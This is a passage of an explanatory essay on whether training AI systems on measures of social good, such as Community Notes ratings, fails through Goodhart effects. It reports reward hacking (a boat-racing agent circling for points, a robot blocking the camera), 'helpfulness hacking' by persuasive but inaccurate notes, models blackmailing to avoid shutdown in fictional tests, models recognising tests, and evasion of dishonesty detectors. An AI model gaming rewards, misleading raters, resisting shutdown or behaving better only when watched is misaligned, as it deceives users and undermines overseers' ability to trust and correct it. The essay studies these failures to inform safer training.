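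2. The measure and the good differ somewhere.
3. Strong enough optimization reaches the cases where they differ.
4. So training on the measure eventually stops serving the good.

Maier and colleagues make a similar argument about general-purpose AI as a whole. Each premise has some merit, but the conclusion depends heavily on the word "eventually". The premises don't establish how large the difference is, or whether anyone would train a model long enough to reach it.

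### Testing the premises

The first premise describes reinforcement learning well, because the algorithm needs a number to maximize, but it fits imitation learning less well. A developer can train a model on examples of good answers without defining what makes them good, and the model does best by reproducing them, which is what the developer intends. But someone still has to choose the examples, and the model has to apply what it learned to situations they don't cover.

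Maier and colleagues stress that this last problem would remain even with a perfect measure. In their example, an image model that learned to recognise insects from nature photographs may fail when the background changes, because it has associated insects with foliage. Similarly, a model that gave honest answers throughout its training on history questions might have learned a behaviour that matches honesty only on that subject.

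The second premise is hard to deny for a good like fairness. People's preferences are vague and depend on context, and Maier and colleagues add that even one person's preferences are rarely consistent enough to put on a single scale. This is a problem for their own argument, because it relies on theorems about tails that assume a goal that gives every possible model a number. If there is no such goal, the theorems can't show that training moves away from it. The practical worry remains, though, because people can agree that a particular outcome, such as a false note on a true post, is a failure without agreeing on a complete scale.

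For some tasks the difference is small. A program can check every step of a formal proof, which leaves little to exploit except a badly stated theorem.

Many examples support the third premise, including chatbots that padded their answers with irrelevant facts. In a boat-racing game that Maier and colleagues cite, an AI agent learned to circle endlessly, collecting points at checkpoints, instead of finishing the race. These cases show that optimization can exploit the difference between a training objective and the intended goal, but not how much optimization that takes.

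Developers can therefore reply that they will stop early, or use a model too limited to learn elaborate tricks. Maier and colleagues recommend both kinds of limit, but if, as they hold, nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, it is hard to say where to set them. A developer doesn't always need to know in advance, though. If fact-checkers examine a sample of the model's answers after each stage of training, the developer can stop when accuracy stops rising, even if the reward is still going up. This is good enough for harms that people can undo, such as a batch of misleading notes. It is much less reassuring about the harm that most worries Maier and colleagues, an AI system that resists correction.

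Another reply is that a measure's errors may have light tails, so further optimization can keep helping. The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined provide mildly encouraging evidence of this. But the texts those models scored came from existing chatbots, and training against a reward model can produce kinds of text that no chatbot wrote before.

Developers can also repair a measure when it fails. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes an experiment in which people judged a robot's attempts to grasp objects. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it had grasped the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

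That repair was possible because the researchers could see the trick. It may also be easier to fix a measure than to remove what a model has already learned. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that leaving bad examples out of the training data often works surprisingly poorly. In the training it studied, one model learns from answers written by another, the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test, but dropping the prompts did not. A developer who finds that a measure rewarded the wrong answers may therefore have to replace them with better ones, not just delete them.

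The argument is a sound warning against optimizing a measure without limit or supervision. It doesn't show that training on a social-good measure fails at the levels of optimization developers use. Whether it fails there depends on whether developers would notice the problem in time.

### Training on Community Notes ratings

Training for agreement began with a task in which the participants' approval was most of the goal. In 2022, Michiel Bakker and colleagues trained a language model to write statements that a group with differing opinions would endorse. A reward model predicted how each member would judge a statement, and the researchers combined these predictions into a group score. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented a system that drafts a group statement, collects the members' criticisms and revises it. If the members say that a statement expresses what they agree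 on, there is little left to check, although they may all be mistaken about the facts.

With corrections to social media posts, there is a good deal left to check. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed training models to write them in a similar way. Bakker is one of the paper's authors, and three others worked on Community Notes at X. They call the method reinforcement learning from community feedback, and it would work as follows:

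1. Train a reward model on past ratings to predict how different types of users would rate a given note.
2. Have a language model draft notes, and predict these ratings for each draft.
3. Combine the predictions into the helpfulness score that the draft can expect.
4. Use this score as the reward in training.

Human raters would still decide which notes appear, and their ratings would feed into later training.

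In an invented example of such a reward, the reward model predicts ratings between 0 and 1 from people at three viewpoints. The score is the intercept of a line fitted to the three ratings, which here equals their average.

| Draft | Rater at −1 | Rater at 0 | Rater at +1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, and says plainly that a politician's claim is false | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| Accurate, but only adds background | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
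| Well written, but misstates what its source found | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

Training on this score would favour the misleading draft most and the plain correction least.

Li and colleagues warn that a model that maximizes the score may learn to write persuasive notes that seem neutral but aren't accurate, which they call "helpfulness hacking". They expect this risk to grow as models improve, because a capable model can assemble what looks like solid evidence for nearly any claim. They also warn that a model trained only to raise the predicted score would quickly settle on a single bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. Some of the notes that Meta displayed before the 2026 midterms added unnecessary context, which suggests that people also drift toward bland, inoffensive notes without any training.

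A more accurate reward model would not prevent helpfulness hacking, because people may really approve of a misleading note. Real ratings can correct the model when it overestimates how much people will like a note, but when people do like a misleading one, their ratings confirm the model's prediction.

Li and colleagues argue that trust in Community Notes comes from the people who evaluate the notes, not the people who write them, so AI writers need not weaken it. This argument is reasonable as long as the writers know little about the raters. The better a writer can predict the ratings, the less the raters serve as an independent check. Similarly, if a teacher has seen the exam paper and prepared the class for those questions, the marks are a worse measure of what the pupils know.

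To counter blandness, the paper suggests also rewarding notes that are new in style, framing or research. But novelty is another proxy, and an odd one for corrections, since the best answer to a recurring rumour is often the one that worked last time. The proposals for helping raters seem more useful against hacking. One AI program could look for counter-evidence and misused sources while another defended the note, and the rater would judge between them. In ten minutes, a rater could then catch errors that would otherwise take an hour to find, though the debate would do little to expose an error that both programs made.

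X has already put something like the proposal into practice. Its automated note writer uses CN Grok, the version of Grok that X trained on what raters had found helpful. Miller and colleagues only outline this training, so it is unclear how closely it follows the 2025 paper. Their evaluation also relies mainly on ratings, which can't reveal helpfulness hacking. Outside developers can't easily run the experiment because X forbids them to train a foundation or frontier model on its content.

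X's setup would allow a good test, however. Sometimes CN Grok and the ordinary version of Grok each wrote a note that passed every filter. The program then submitted CN Grok's note and, on a random tenth of posts, could also submit ordinary Grok's. Fact-checkers could compare these pairs without knowing which model wrote which note. If CN Grok's notes won more approval but contained more errors, training on ratings would be the most likely cause, although the two models also worked from different instructions.

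### Training on reasons

A developer can also train a model on explanations of why some conduct is better, hoping that it will apply them in situations that training did not score. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Teaching Claude Why* at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over three tests that used fictional dilemmas. In one, the model learns that a company is about to shut it down and that the person responsible is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail.

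The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but misbehaviour fell only to 15%. They also tried using the reward model from Claude's ordinary training to pick the examples, which worked even less well. They think this reward model, like Claude itself, was bad at evaluating such situations.

The researchers then changed how they produced the examples. They gave the assistant extra guidance while it wrote its answers, such as to oppose deception and to admit uncertainty about the right course of action, and deleted this guidance before training. The resulting answers more often discussed the ethics of the choice instead of only passing up the chance to misbehave.

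| Training examples | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, assistant behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, assistant behaves well and discusses why | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

In the advice examples, a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight asked the assistant what to do. These examples did not resemble the tests and contained only about 1/28 as much text as the largest set of similar dilemmas.

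Both approaches almost eliminated misbehaviour in the tests. In separate automated audits of the models' conduct, however, training on dilemmas like those in the tests brought no improvement, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. A developer who saw only the test scores would have thought the two models equally safe. Training on near-copies of a test also makes the test useless as a warning, which is why Kutasov and colleagues call the practice risky.

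The experiment compared kinds of training examples; it did not compare training on reasons with training on scores. All the models in the table learned by imitation, although the researchers report similar effects when they trained with rewards on the same prompts. The advice examples also involved a judgement of quality, because Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%. The first premise of the pessimistic argument therefore holds in a weaker form. Some judge still had to decide which answers were good, but the model in training had no score it could keep raising by gaming that judge.

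A model that gives good reasons may not act on them. The reasons in these examples were explanations to the user, not a record of what produced the answer. Some evidence suggests that the training did more than teach models to recite reasons. In a related experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution, and the models that remembered its content better also blackmailed less. Training on a large set of such documents, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But the models answered differently when the researchers asked "what do you think" instead of what Claude thinks, which casts doubt on whether the training made them sincere.

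Background documents can also change what a model learns from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different descriptions of how they should behave, then trained them all further on the same examples. The models could end up with different values, yet a score based only on those examples might not show the difference.

The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. This was an easy test, because the researchers chose training environments meant to make the model less harmful. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to game its rewards in environments that encourage it.

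Rewards can sometimes improve conduct broadly too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded an OpenAI model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The model then scored better on dozens of benchmarks of good conduct, including in areas outside the training, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. This is the strongest evidence here against the pessimistic conclusion, because the model was trained to raise a score and its conduct improved beyond what was rewarded. However, the benchmarks are also measures, and may miss the same problems as the reward. The result also doesn't show what much more training on the same reward would do.

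*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published by Anthropic seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, is less hopeful. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His team studies what happens inside models, so it sees failures that a benchmark might miss. Both findings can be right, because an average over dozens of benchmarks can rise while a model still behaves badly in particular settings.

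Variety in training seems to help. When Kutasov and colleagues added varied instructions and descriptions of unneeded tools to their safety exercises, the model improved faster on the dilemmas. But developers may now learn less about why a model acted by reading the reasons it writes. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

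### Choosing and protecting the measures

Anthropic could tell its two nearly perfect models apart only because it had audits it had not trained on. OpenAI had no such check in April 2025, when its user trial of the new GPT-4o measured approval in much the same way as the training did. These cases give a good reason to keep some measures out of training. For instance, training a model against a dishonesty detector can teach it to evade the detector rather than to be honest.

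Developers can make a held-out measure less reliable even if they never train on it, because they optimize for it slightly whenever they use it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose 20 versions are equally good, and the measure has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The top-scoring version will, on average, look about 3.7 points better than it is. Retesting that version on new questions gives a more accurate estimate.

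A model may also recognise when it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that it had also become much better at recognising them. When researchers partly suppressed the internal signal connected with this awareness, its rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sonnet 4.5 was also one of only two released models that Anthropic had trained on dilemmas resembling its blackmail test. That training may have helped it recognise tests, although other differences between the models could explain the improvement.

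Auditing random samples of real output partly avoids this problem, since a model gets no signal about which of its ordinary answers someone will check. Audits needn't take much work when errors are common. If 5% of displayed notes contain an error, fact-checkers would need to examine about 435 notes from before a change and 435 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10%. X's own AI writer had about 3,600 notes rated helpful in June 2026 alone. X already asks selected contributors for ratings, which makes the ratings harder to rig but doesn't check them against the facts.

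Such an audit would probably miss rare failures. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, a sample of 435 will contain no dangerous answer about 65% of the time. And auditors can't obtain a ground truth for questions like whether a friend deserved an apology, however much they spend.

Some evidence supports training on several measures together. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that searched for training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy, one at a time. The agents tuned each method on several safety benchmarks at once and tried to preserve the model's general ability. The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark the agents had not used and in audits with longer conversations. Each training run took about half an hour on a single processor, so the optimization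 was fairly light. The result therefore fits the reply that a measure can be safe when developers don't optimize for it heavily.

Using several measures helps only if they fail in different ways. Thumbs-up ratings and return visits both reflect satisfaction, so flattery can raise both. A source check and a panel of readers from opposing parties have less in common, because flattery won't get a note past the source check and a good source won't make an insulting note acceptable to both parties. Two language models judging the same answers share many of their mistakes, so they are less independent than they may seem.

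If a developer computes the reward by adding several measures together, a very high score on one can make up for failure on another, even if the high-scoring measure has a small weight. Suppose passing a source check earns 1 point, while predicted approval starts at zero, has no upper limit and has a weight of 0.1. An answer that fails the check still earns a higher reward than one that passes if its approval score is more than 10 points higher. If the developer caps the approval score at 5, approval can add at most half a point, so an answer that fails the check can't outscore one that passes.

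A cap of this kind also prevents the failure that Kwa and colleagues described, in which a model raises its average reward by very rarely giving an answer with an enormous score. Frankel and Kartik's case for giving manipulable data less weight supports the same caution. Both arguments come from mathematical models, not experiments with caps on chatbots. A drawback of a cap is that it treats all answers scoring above it as equally good.

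Developers can also reward a model's conduct instead of its audience's attitude. A checker can establish whether a cited page supports a claim, whether the model corrects itself when given better evidence, and whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Damani and colleagues' experiment with a proper scoring rule gives good evidence for rewarding well-calibrated confidence, at least on questions with known answers. The case for rewarding accurate citations and self-correction rests more on how the incentive works. For example, flattering the audience doesn't change whether a cited page supports a claim.

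A model can easily game a reward that only counts instances of good conduct. Rewarding sources produces more links, and rewarding corrections could even teach a model to make small mistakes and then correct them. The reward should therefore depend on whether the source supports the claim and how much the corrected error mattered. Community Notes raters already mark some of their reasons, such as incorrect information or biased language, so a developer could give complaints about accuracy more weight than complaints about tone. These reasons would still reflect what raters believe, and a partisan rater can call a true statement incorrect.

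Rewarding conduct also helps with some questions that have no right answer. Nobody can grade a chatbot's verdict on whether to raise taxes on the rich, but a checker can test whether it quoted studies correctly and whether it presented opinions as facts. A chatbot could pass both checks and still mention only the studies that favour one side. Readers on both sides of the tax debate are more likely to notice what it left out, so their ratings are worth collecting even when a checker has approved every sentence.
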